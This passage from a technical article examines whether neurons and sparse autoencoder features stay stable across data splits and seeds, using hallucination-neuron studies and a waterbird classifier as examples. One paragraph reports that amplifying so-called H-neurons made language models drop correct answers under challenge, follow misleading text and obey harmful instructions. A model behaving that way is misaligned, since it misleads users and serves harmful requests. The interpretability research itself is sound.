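So the same two units can pass or fail depending on the penalty. The L2 result describes the pair better, but it splits the weight between them, which makes each unit look weaker. A unit with an equally strong link to the label and no duplicates would get a weight of 0.27. With ten near-duplicates instead of two, each would get only 0.03, and all ten could fall below a size threshold that the single unit easily exceeds.

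An L2 fit also gives almost every unit some weight, including null units. The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties and tends to select correlated units together. However, Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025) point out in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* that the elastic net often keeps many redundant units.

### The case of the hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the hidden units (neurons) in a language model's feed-forward layers can predict whether the model is hallucinating, or giving a plausible but false answer.

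They asked each model each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron, they measured its contribution relative to its layer's output, averaged separately over the answer words and the other words. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to pick out the answer words of hallucinated responses, and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

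Across six models, classifiers using only these neurons identified hallucinated trivia answers with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They also outperformed the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions, but on questions about things that don't exist, one model's classifier did worse than its random counterpart.

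Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged, and obey harmful instructions. These tests measured compliance rather than the rate of factual errors.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the procedure finds a unique set of neurons. They applied it to Gemma 3 4B, one of the original six models, and to a medical version of the same model. Each has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. They used 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web questions). Like the original team, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly either all ten times or never. But they counted refusals as errors and kept neurons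 with negative as well as positive weights.

Eight neurons in Gemma predicted hallucinated answers on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.974. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA but only 0.628 on NQ-Open.

Cavus and colleagues then ran five diagnostics. They checked whether each selected neuron correlated above 0.7 with an unselected one, how much the selection changed when they resampled the data, and whether an L2 fit ranked the same neurons highest. They also compared interventions on the selected neurons with interventions on random neurons from the same layers, and looked for overlap between selections across datasets and models. The table gives the results of the first three for Gemma. Overlap between two selections is the number of neurons in both divided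 by the number in either.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Highly correlated with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average overlap between resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Also among the top neurons in an L2 fit | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a highly correlated partner outside the selection. The overlap with the L2 ranking was between 0 and 25 per cent, as expected if the L2 fit spreads weight over large groups of similar neurons. With so few neurons, however, one more match would change these percentages a lot.

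Cavus and colleagues used five bootstrap resamples, each drawn at random with replacement from the same examples, rather than a split-half test. Each resample contains about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and any two share about 40 per cent of the original examples. A chance pattern in the shared examples can affect both selections, so selections from disjoint halves would probably have overlapped less.

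Low overlap does not show that the selected neurons are sampling accidents either. If ten pairs of duplicate neurons carried the information and every fit picked one neuron from each pair at random, all the fits would predict equally well, but their average overlap would be only about 0.35. Cavus and colleagues' figures are higher than this, so they are compatible with a completely stable signal.

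The selections also differed between datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Four is far more than two random draws from 348,160 neurons would produce. Three neurons also recurred between Gemma on TriviaQA and the medical model on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest further tests of one neuron in layer 16, which appeared in both comparisons.

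### What happened when researchers changed the neurons

Cavus and colleagues' interventions had small effects. Setting the nine neurons selected on TriviaQA to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, and setting seven neurons to zero in the medical model lowered its accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that they were larger than random neurons would produce.

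That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because the test compared the altered model with the unaltered one. In Gemma, the control with random neurons scored 48.2 per cent, so removing random neurons produced more than half of the 2.4-point drop. The direction of the change is also hard to interpret, because removing neurons that cause hallucinations should have made the answers more accurate. The selection may have included neurons that support correct answers.

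Two other teams found no reliable effect on factual errors. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, set the selected neurons to zero in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by only about 0.2 percentage points. Tripling the activations made no significant difference either. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested 16 combinations of model and medical dataset, and interventions on the selected neurons or directions did not differ significantly from the controls in any of them.

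Redundancy could explain these weak effects, since removing D leaves D′ in place. But the results would look the same if the neurons only reflected a hallucination that arose elsewhere in the model.

### Information and the units that carry it

The evidence that the models contain information about hallucination is much stronger than the evidence that particular neurons carry it. Cavus and colleagues trained a classifier on NQ-Open and tested it on BioASQ, where it reached an AUROC of 0.809. The neurons selected on NQ-Open evidently carried information that was useful for BioASQ, even though a new L1 fit on BioASQ selected none of them.

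Results from random sets of neurons also suggest that many neurons carry the same information. Vankadaru and colleagues tested four models on about 21,000 medical questions each. Selected neurons had a clear advantage over random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and random sets had caught up by about 300 neurons. With 500 random neurons from the best layer, the AUROC was within 0.01 of their best result in every model. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) found that selection also helped with very small sets on general questions, while larger random sets were competitive. These results are consistent with the advantage over random neurons that Gao and colleagues reported, because their sets were small (about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B).

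The information itself may depend on the subject area. Vaddi and Vaddi studied five models in six areas, including law, finance and computer code. Their classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the area they were trained on and 0.563 in others. Cavus and colleagues' classifiers transferred better, perhaps because all three of their datasets consist of factual questions. Even within one area, the sets of neurons Vaddi and Vaddi selected had an average overlap of only 0.467 when they retrained with different random seeds. They take this overlap as evidence of a genuine signal, but it also means that a single list of neurons doesn't reliably show where the signal is.

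Selections can be more stable than this. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used sparse classifiers to detect machine-written text from 9,216 hidden activations. The sets of selected neurons had an overlap of 0.67 to 0.76 between cross-validation runs, and the 45 to 62 neurons selected in at least 12 of 15 runs were alone enough to reach 86.5 to 97.2 per cent accuracy. Cross-validation runs normally share much of their training data, which raises the overlap. Still, the result suggests that sparse selection works better for some properties than for others.

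A split-sample report should therefore distinguish the claim that the information is present from the claim that particular units carry it. The analyst can test the first claim by fitting a classifier on one half of the data and measuring its accuracy on the other, whichever units it uses. The second claim requires evidence that the same units, or at least the same groups of units, recur.

### Testing groups of units

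A simple remedy for vote splitting is to count how often at least one member of a group is selected. Faletto and Bien use this count in a procedure called cluster stability selection.

1. Group units whose activations are highly correlated, without using the labels.
2. Draw complementary pairs of half-samples and select units in each half, as in ordinary stability selection.
3. Count a group as selected in a half-sample if the fit selects at least one of its members.
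4. Keep every group whose share of half-samples reaches the threshold.
5. Replace each group with one variable for later use, such as an average of its members.

D and D′ would pass as a group, because at least one of them is selected in nearly every half. The bird classifier's owner can form the groups from unlabelled photographs, which leaves the test images untouched. An analyst who has already run stability selection can count the halves in which at least one member of a group was selected, without refitting anything.

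Faletto and Bien offer three ways to build the combined variable. The analyst can weight the members by how often each was selected, weight them equally, or keep only the most frequently selected one. Equal weights are best for prediction when all members are equally noisy. Weighting by selection frequency worked best in a simulation that mixed strong and weak copies of the same variable.

They also simulated 200 observations of 100 features. Ten features were noisy copies of an important hidden variable, ten had weaker effects of their own, and 80 were irrelevant. Ordinary stability selection tended to rank the weaker features above the copies, which made its predictions worse. Cluster stability selection predicted better even when it kept only one member of each group, and better still when it averaged the members. For most list lengths, ordinary stability selection gave the most reproducible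 lists because it so consistently left out the copies, which carried the most useful information.

Faletto and Bien then predicted the flowering time of 1,058 strains of a small plant, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, from 1,000 genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are often highly correlated. Across 100 random divisions of the data, cluster stability selection with frequency-based weights produced the model with the lowest prediction error.

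Shah and Samworth's bound also applies to groups of units. If 1,000 units form 400 groups and each half-sample selects 20 groups, at most 1.25 groups with below-average selection probability should pass a threshold of 0.9. If each half-sample instead selects 20 of the 1,000 separate units, the bound is 0.5. Grouping loosens the bound by reducing the number of candidates, but it may also reduce the number selected per half-sample when several selected units belong to the same group.

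### Testing a subspace instead

Groups work well when units fall into clear clusters, but less well when a combination of many units can replace one unit, as in the wide networks described above. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by comparing subspaces. The subspace of a set of units is the set of all weighted sums of their activations.

A single unit's stability score is the share of its variance that the selected units can predict, averaged over the half-samples. Suppose D and D′ have a correlation of 0.99 and each half-sample selects exactly one of them. D scores 1 when it is selected and $0.99^2$, or about 0.98, when D′ is. Its average is about 0.99, so it easily passes.

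The score for a set of units depends on the direction in its subspace that the half-samples capture least well. A set containing both D and D′ fails because the half-samples rarely capture the small difference between them. The method therefore returns several alternative sets, some with D and others with D′. In breast cancer data, Zhang and colleagues point to two pairs of nearly interchangeable genes, with correlations of 0.974 and 0.994. Taking one gene from each pair gives four equally reasonable models.

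In one of their simulations with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection selected no features and had a mean squared prediction error of 17.38. Cluster stability selection selected eight features and had an error of 9.20, while the subspace method selected 12 and had an error of 0.32. They designed this example to show the weakness of the older methods, so the gap will often be smaller in other data.

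*Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) instead converts the features into uncorrelated variables before selection. This prevents vote splitting, but a new variable may mix several of the original units, which makes it harder to trace the result back to any one of them.

### What a group verdict gives up

A group verdict does not show which unit is responsible. If D and D′ pass together, the owner knows that the classifier's units contain a stable signal for webbed feet, but not whether D would have passed alone. That is enough for monitoring or prediction, but not for interpreting or editing D.

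Members of a group may also respond to different things that often occur together in the dataset. With the 95 per cent skew in the bird images, a perfect detector of waterbirds and a perfect detector of water backgrounds would correlate at 0.9. Most grouping rules would put them together, and the group would pass the test even though one member tracks the category and the other tracks a shortcut. Before accepting a group, the analyst should look at what each member responds to, particularly on images where their activations differ.

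Large groups can also pass the selection threshold by chance. Suppose a group contains 50 loosely related null units, each with a 5 per cent selection probability, and the fit selects them nearly independently. At least one enters in about 92 per cent of half-samples, so the group passes a threshold of 0.9. The error bound does not prevent this, because it covers only groups with a low selection probability. Faletto and Bien merged plant variants into one group whenever a chain of correlations above 0.5 connected them. This rule can produce large groups whose members are only loosely related. A stricter grouping rule reduces the risk, and running the procedure with shuffled labels shows whether large groups pass too easily.

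### Rare categories and units that work in combination

A relevant unit can also fail when no other unit duplicates it. Grebes are waterbirds with lobed toes instead of webbed feet. Suppose a unit detects lobed toes perfectly, but only ten of the 2,000 test images show a grebe. If a half contains $k$ grebes, the unit's z-score for "waterbird" in that half is about $\sqrt{k}$, so it takes at least seven grebes to exceed 2.5. Passing in both halves would take 14 grebes, so the unit can never pass.

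Vankadaru and colleagues had the same shortage. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 gave only 89 hallucinated answers out of 4,992, so the fifth of the data held out for interventions contained about 18. They warn that comparisons with so few positive cases have little power. An analyst can check for this in advance by calculating whether a perfect detector would pass the test. If it would not, the analyst needs more examples of the rare category.

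Other units matter only in combination. Suppose unit E responds to long legs and unit F to long necks. Half the waterbirds are herons, which have both, and half are ducks, which have neither. The landbirds all have one or the other, in equal numbers. Each unit is then active on half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds, so both get output weights near zero, even when fitted together, although the two units together determine the category exactly.

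This matters mainly for units in earlier layers, since the last layer only adds up its units' contributions and could not use E and F in this way either. The analyst can add the product of two activations as a new candidate, but 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs, so choosing a few pairs using the network's training images is more practical.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that early layers of language models represent many word sequences, such as "social security", through combinations of neurons that each respond to many unrelated sequences. Each neuron may have only a weak link to the phrase, so a test of individual units can easily miss it. A weighted sum of the neurons is sometimes enough to detect the phrase. The analyst can learn the weights from data outside the test and then test the sum as if it were a single unit.

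## When the hidden units are learned again on each half

Refitting only the output weights leaves the hidden units unchanged, so the analyst always knows which two weights to compare. With full retraining, each half produces its own 1,000 units, and the owner of the waterbird classifier has to match the units across the halves before comparing any weights.

### Why unit 17 need not correspond to unit 17

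The numbering of hidden units is arbitrary. If two units swap places, along with their incoming and output weights, every class score stays the same, because a score is the sum of the units' contributions. There are about $10^{2567}$ ways to order 1,000 units, and all of them give the same function. If two networks learned the same 1,000 units in unrelated orders, matching the units by number would pair only one correctly on average.

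Scale is arbitrary too. Many networks use units of the form $h_j(x) = \max(0,\, v_j \cdot x + c_j)$, where $v_j$ holds the incoming weights and $c_j$ is an offset. For any positive number $a$,

$$w_j \max(0,\, v_j \cdot x + c_j) = \frac{w_j}{a} \max(0,\, a v_j \cdot x + a c_j).$$

A unit in one network may therefore have large activations and a small output weight while its match in the other network has the reverse. Standardising the activations removes this difference. Some older networks use the tanh function, whose output can be negative, so a unit's activations can also have the opposite sign from its match's. Reversing the signs of both the incoming and output weights of a tanh unit leaves the network's output unchanged, so a correlation of −0.95 between two such units indicates a match. The analyst then has to reverse the sign of one output weight before comparing the signs of the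 two.

### Matching units by their activations

Activations on the same photographs give the two networks something in common.

1. Run both networks on a third set of photographs that neither trained on, and record every activation.
2. Correlate each unit in one network with each unit in the other.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.
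4. Drop every pair whose correlation is no higher than unrelated networks would produce, or falls below a stricter threshold.
5. Put the activations on a common scale and compare the output weights of the remaining pairs.

The last step can use each network's own output weights. These weights fit chance patterns in the half of the images they were trained on, but the other network was not trained on that half.

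Suppose each network has only three units. In the first network, they respond to bill shape, water and a quirk of lighting, and they have these correlations with the units of the second network:

| First network | Second network: unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 (bill shape) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Unit 2 (water) | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Unit 3 (lighting) | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

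Of the six possible pairings, the best matches bill shape with unit 3 of the second network, water with unit 1 and lighting with unit 2, for a total of 1.94. The next best totals 1.22. The lighting unit is most similar to unit 1, but the water unit matches unit 1 much more closely, so the lighting unit is paired with unit 2. With a threshold of 0.7, the analyst keeps the pairs for bill shape and water and reports the lighting unit as unmatched.

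Suppose the output weights are 0.8, 1.3 and 0.4 in the first network and 1.2, −0.5 and 0.7 in the second. Comparing units with the same number would reject the water unit, because 1.3 and −0.5 have different signs, and accept the lighting unit. After matching, bill shape has weights of 0.8 and 0.7, and water has 1.3 and 1.2. The lighting unit has no match in the second network, so there is no second weight that could agree or disagree with its 0.4.

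The threshold needs a chance baseline. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 unrelated units, a unit's best correlation would typically be about 0.10. That baseline is too low for real networks, since even untrained units respond to things like brightness. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen measured how differently a network responds to each pair of images, then correlated these differences between networks. Two untrained networks had an average similarity of 0.619, about the same as two networks trained to recognise shapes (0.624). Their measure compares whole layers rather than single units, but the result is a good reason to match the trained network against an untrained one as well.

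Matching units by their correlation over all photographs can also pair the wrong ones. If a bill detector and a webbed-feet detector each have a correlation of 0.85 with the label, their correlation with each other will be about 0.72, even if they are related only through the label. Computing the correlations separately among waterbirds and among landbirds avoids this. It requires labels for the third set, which does no harm because neither network trained on those photographs.

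Matching units by their output weights, however, would make the test circular. If both networks contain 1,000 null units with random output weights, and the analyst ranks the units in each network by weight and pairs those of equal rank, only about 18 of the 1,000 pairs will have different signs, purely because of how they were paired. Adding more classes does not solve the problem, because each unit has 1,000 potential partners. With ten classes, about one null unit in six would have a potential partner whose output weights correlate above 0.9 with its own.

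### Separating the data from the random start

Two networks trained on different halves usually also start from different random weights, which the computer generates from a number called the seed. The seed often determines the order of the training examples too. If a unit from one network has no match in the other, either the different images or the different seed could be responsible. A two-by-two design, which trains a network on each half with each of two seeds, can separate these effects.

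| | Same seed | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Same half | The same network twice, apart from rounding differences | Effect of the random start |
| Different halves | Effect of the data, with a shared start that makes matching easier | Both effects together |

Training with the same five seeds on each half gives ten networks. They form 20 pairs with the same half and different seeds, five with different halves and the same seed, and 20 in which both differ. Suppose 60 per cent of units have a match when only the seed differs, and 50 per cent when both differ. Of the 50 per cent left unmatched when both differ, 40 points then come from changing the seed and another ten from changing the images.

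The two cells with different seeds show the effect of the data most clearly, since networks with the same seed may match partly because unit 17 started in the same place in both. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, raise this concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its developers used the same seed for every autoencoder, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that another team's success in matching features between adjacent layers depended on that shared seed.

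The same explanation may apply to a result about pruning, which means setting some of a model's weights to zero. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three small language models before and after pruning. Only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of features matched between different seeds on the same model, while 50 to 80 per cent matched between an original model and a lightly pruned one. They interpret the gap as a sign that their comparisons measure real effects of pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons, and if both autoencoders in a pair started from that seed, the shared start could account for much of the gap.

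In the 1990s, LeBaron and Weigend's *Evaluating Neural Network Predictors by Bootstrapping* compared the two sources of variation. The networks forecast daily trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange from 12 measures of recent volume and prices. LeBaron and Weigend randomly divided about 6,200 days into training, validation and test sets 2,523 times, and each time trained a new network with two to six hidden units. For comparison, they trained 697 networks with different starting weights and settings on a single division. Forecast accuracy varied much more across the divisions than across the 697 networks.

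This does not show that hidden units depend more on the data than on the random start. LeBaron and Weigend measured forecast accuracy, and their test days changed along with their training days, so some divisions may have been harder to forecast. The performance of a linear model trained on the same divisions had a correlation of 0.936 with that of the networks. Two networks can also forecast equally well with quite different hidden units, and measuring forecast accuracy would not reveal the difference.

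### How often sparse autoencoder features recur

The best recent evidence on whether individual units recur comes from sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels. Most of the studies vary the random seed rather than the data. The results can therefore indicate whether training finds a similar unit again, but not whether its output weights for a category agree.

These studies mostly match features by their weights instead of their activations. Each feature has a decoder vector, the direction it adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the language model's activations. Autoencoders trained on the same layer rebuild the same activations, so researchers can compare their decoder vectors directly with cosine similarity. A common threshold for a match is 0.7.

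Decoder weights are outgoing weights, so their similarity after matching needs a chance baseline. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one set of decoder vectors, which kept their arrangement but broke any link to the other set. After the rotation, no pair reached a similarity of 0.7. In the real matches, the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for a feature and its second-best match. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore far above chance in this setting.

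Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order for both. They matched the features once by incoming weights and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Of the features, 42 per cent were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. When they trained autoencoders with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features still appeared in only one autoencoder.

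A position paper takes a more hopeful view. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency, and propose averaging the similarity over all matched pairs. If $a_j$ and $a'_j$ are the decoder vectors of two autoencoders with $m$ features, scaled to length 1, their measure is

$$\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|a_j \cdot a'_{\pi(j)}\right|,$$

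where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Their best autoencoders for Pythia-160M reached about 0.80. This is less at odds with the 42 per cent than it seems, because an average similarity is not a share of features above a threshold. Song and colleagues also used half as many features, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller autoencoders agree more. In addition, they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 describes what careful tuning can achieve rather than what a typical pair of runs would give.

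Comparing two runs shows whether a feature recurred once, but estimating how likely it is to recur takes many runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of them, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent.

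Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of features that almost never recur fell early in training, then levelled off, and was about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens (words or parts of words). Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement after longer training.

The amount of data matters separately from the number of training steps. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) kept the number of steps fixed and varied the number of different activations used to train each autoencoder. They compared each autoencoder with a reference trained on 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. For one common type of autoencoder, the proportion of shared features rose from 2 per cent with 5 million activations to 17 per cent with 25 million and 29 per cent with 50 million.

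The autoencoders trained on 25 or 50 million activations rebuilt the model's activations almost as well as the reference did, but reproducible features appeared only with much more training data. Even with 5 million activations, matching by incoming weights and matching by decoder vectors gave the same partner for 67 per cent of features, but many of these partners were poor matches. In one example from a different type of autoencoder, a feature for the word "average" was paired with one for mathematical formatting.

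The runs that Ghosh and colleagues compared may also have started from the same weights. In two of their three printed example pairs, the feature has the same index number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely with thousands of features if the starting weights were unrelated. Different seeds might have given even lower match rates.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, an autoencoder trained on a fixed share of it learns the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof requires that both have the same objective, that training gets close to the best solution, and that the best solution is unique apart from the order of the features. More data cannot guarantee the last two conditions. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many different solutions that training can reach.

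The closest comparison to a classifier retrained on two halves is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which varied the data. The study used two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, and trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on five collections of text. These were the full collection, the texts based on Wikipedia, the remaining texts, and the two parts of a random partition. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the features matched, depending on the pair. Matching by activations instead gave a similar range of 22 to 61 per cent.

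As a baseline, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset. At most 15 per cent of these directions matched, and usually almost none did, so similarity between the texts alone does not explain the overlap between autoencoders. However, the full collection shares texts with the others, which probably makes some pairs easier to match than two disjoint halves would be.

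The match rates are hard to compare directly, because both the conditions and the definition of a match vary.

| Study | Model | What varied | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Seed | Same partner by both sets of weights, both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | As above | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Seed | Average similarity of matched pairs | 0.80 |
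| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Seed | Any decoder vector at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Seed | At least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma and Llama, 1–2 billion weights | Seed | Each is the other's best match, at least 0.7 | 1.1–3.9% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Amount of data | As for Paulo and Belrose | 2–29% |
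| Peng and colleagues | Two text-embedding models | Texts | One-to-one, at least 0.7 | 26–59% |

Borobia and colleagues' very low rates may be due to their small training set of 1.5 million tokens. The type of autoencoder matters too, but the studies disagree about how. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 per cent of features were stable with an L1 penalty, compared with 52 per cent when the autoencoder kept a fixed number of active features. However, the L1 autoencoder rebuilt the activations less accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found the L1 type more consistent. Song and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because their L1 autoencoders had many features that were rarely active.

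Lim and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that all their runs received the data in the same order. The same was true of the runs in Paulo and Belrose and in Gerasimov and colleagues. This probably makes the features easier to match than they would be if the network were retrained on different images.

### Features that do not recur

A feature without a match in another run may still carry information that recurs across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, and that these dimensions are largely the same from run to run. The main directions among one run's unstable features accounted for much of the variation among another's. The runs seem to divide roughly the same region into different features.

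They reproduced this effect with artificial data made from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe a plane equally well. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it explains all the unstable features in GPT-2.

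Spare capacity can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 features on artificial data that contained only 80. The learned features included close matches for the true ones (average similarity 0.95), but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Several learned features could represent the same true feature, and each run learned a different selection.

Lim and colleagues found that more crowded features recurred more often, the reverse of what they had expected. They measured crowding as a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder. Crowding alone distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a feature was active. They suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts, for which every run learns many features. Near-duplicates inside one network can still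 split the vote in an L1 fit, as D and D′ do, even if training reliably finds both again.

Before concluding that an unmatched unit was an accident, the bird classifier's owner can try to predict its activation from all the units in the other network. The prediction needs testing on photographs not used to fit it, because 1,000 units can fit the activations on 1,000 photographs perfectly. If the prediction succeeds on the new photographs, the other network contains the same information, but spread over several units. The original unit's output weight then has no single counterpart, so the owner cannot make the split-half comparison for that unit alone.

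### Whether recurring features are better

Stable features, which recur across runs, are easier to describe. Gerasimov and colleagues automatically described each feature and checked how well the description predicted when the feature was active. Descriptions of stable features predicted this better, and they also differed in kind. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable features and 32 per cent for stable ones. Paulo and Belrose found the same tendency, with clear exceptions. One feature, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a good description, but the other run had no similar feature.

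However, a good description is weak evidence that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the resulting features could still get high scores for their descriptions. Far fewer of them recurred, so the problem was visible in the recurrence results but not in the descriptions.

Evidence is mixed on whether recurring features affect the model more than other features do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features changed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Borobia and colleagues compared the 100 features that survived pruning best with the 100 that survived worst, and found that removing a feature had about the same effect in both groups. The two results do not directly conflict, because surviving pruning is different from recurring with a new seed.

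Recurring features have an advantage partly because they are common. In Song and colleagues' autoencoders, the average similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. A unit that detects grebes may fail to recur simply because few images show grebes.

Features that are easy to learn also have an advantage in this test. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify objects by texture, which was harder to extract than shape. Pairs of these networks had an average similarity of 0.408, compared with 0.624 for pairs trained on shape. They were less alike than pairs of untrained networks, although their task required them to use texture.

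Networks can even rely on an easy feature when a harder one predicts the label better. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave networks strings of 32 binary digits that contained two clues to the label. A single layer could extract the easy clue, while the hard one required combining digits in a nonlinear way. When the hard clue was right 90 per cent of the time and the easy clue 80 per cent, the networks relied mainly on the easy one. Networks that could use a perfectly reliable easy clue also resembled one another much more than networks for which only the hard clue was informative.

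Ease of learning does not fully explain Gerasimov and colleagues' results, since many of their unstable features were simple word fragments. These fragments were also rare, and perhaps a feature must be both common and easy to extract for training to find it every time. Neither study tests this directly. If so, two retrained bird classifiers could both learn a unit for blue water while only one learned a unit for bill shape, even if bill shape predicted the label better.

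## When a shortcut passes because it is present in both halves

Unit B, which tracks blue water, is easy to learn and also gets almost the same output weight in both halves, because the share of waterbirds over water barely differs between them. About 950 of the 1,000 waterbirds in the owner's 2,000 test images appear over water. A random half contains 475 of those 950 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the share is nearly always between 93 and 97 per cent in both halves.

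Suppose B is the only unit in the fit, and its activation is 1 when the background is water and −1 when it is land. If a share $\lambda$ of each kind of bird appears on its usual background, B's weight in a large sample is $\log(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$. When $\lambda$ is 95 per cent, the weight is 2.94. The standard error in a half of 1,000 images is about 0.15, so B's z-score is about 20. Much weaker shortcuts also pass if the sample is large enough. In the table, a unit passes if its z-scores in both halves exceed 2.5 in absolute value and have the same sign.

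| Birds on their usual background | Chance that B passes, halves of 1,000 | Chance that B passes, halves of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| 52% | 1% | 87% |
| 55% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With more data, the test gets better at detecting every link that exists in the population, including the links that nobody wants.

A stricter threshold would not help, because unit A, the bill detector, has an expected z-score of 3 in each half and would be rejected well before unit B. Repeating the split would not help either, because every random half has nearly the same skew, so B's selection probability is close to 1.

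Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, study methods that divide the data into groups and look for relationships that are the same in every group. Such a method can reject a shortcut only if the shortcut's link to the label differs between groups, a requirement they call falsity exposure. Random halves don't meet this requirement for any shortcut in the dataset, because chance alone decides which half each image joins.

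### Shortcut units in trained networks

The example assumes that a network has a separate unit for the background. Qiu and colleagues looked for such units in a network trained on the Waterbirds images. They refitted its output weights on images in which bird and background were unrelated, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. The bird fit gave 135 units a weight above a small threshold, the background fit gave 72, and only six units were in both groups.

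They interpret this as a separation into two subnetworks. But two random sets of those sizes, drawn from the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of such a network, would share about five. The small overlap shows that we can learn little about a unit's usefulness for one task from its usefulness for the other, but it doesn't show that training keeps the two sets apart. It does mean that many units useful for predicting the background are not needed for predicting the bird.

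Qiu and colleagues ran a more direct test on artificial data with two patterns of bits. They refitted the output weights on two kinds of data and compared the average weights of the two groups of units.

| Output weights | Category-relevant units | Shortcut units |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1.53 | 0.97 |
| Refitted on data with the shortcut | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 |

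A random half corresponds to the second row, where the shortcut units keep a clear weight. Balancing the data nearly removes that weight and leaves the average for the category-relevant units unchanged.

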